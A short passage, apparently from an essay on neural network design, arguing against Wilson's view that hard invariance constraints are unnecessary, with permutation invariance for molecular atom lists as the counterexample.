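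Wilson calls hard constraints unnecessary and arguably undesirable, since researchers can rarely be certain that a rule holds exactly. This is a good reason to avoid them for photographs, where rotation can turn a 6 into a 9, but a weak one for a list of atoms, whose order carries no information. With only a soft bias, the network would have to learn to ignore the order, which its designers already know is irrelevant, and it might still fail to do so on unfamiliar molecules.
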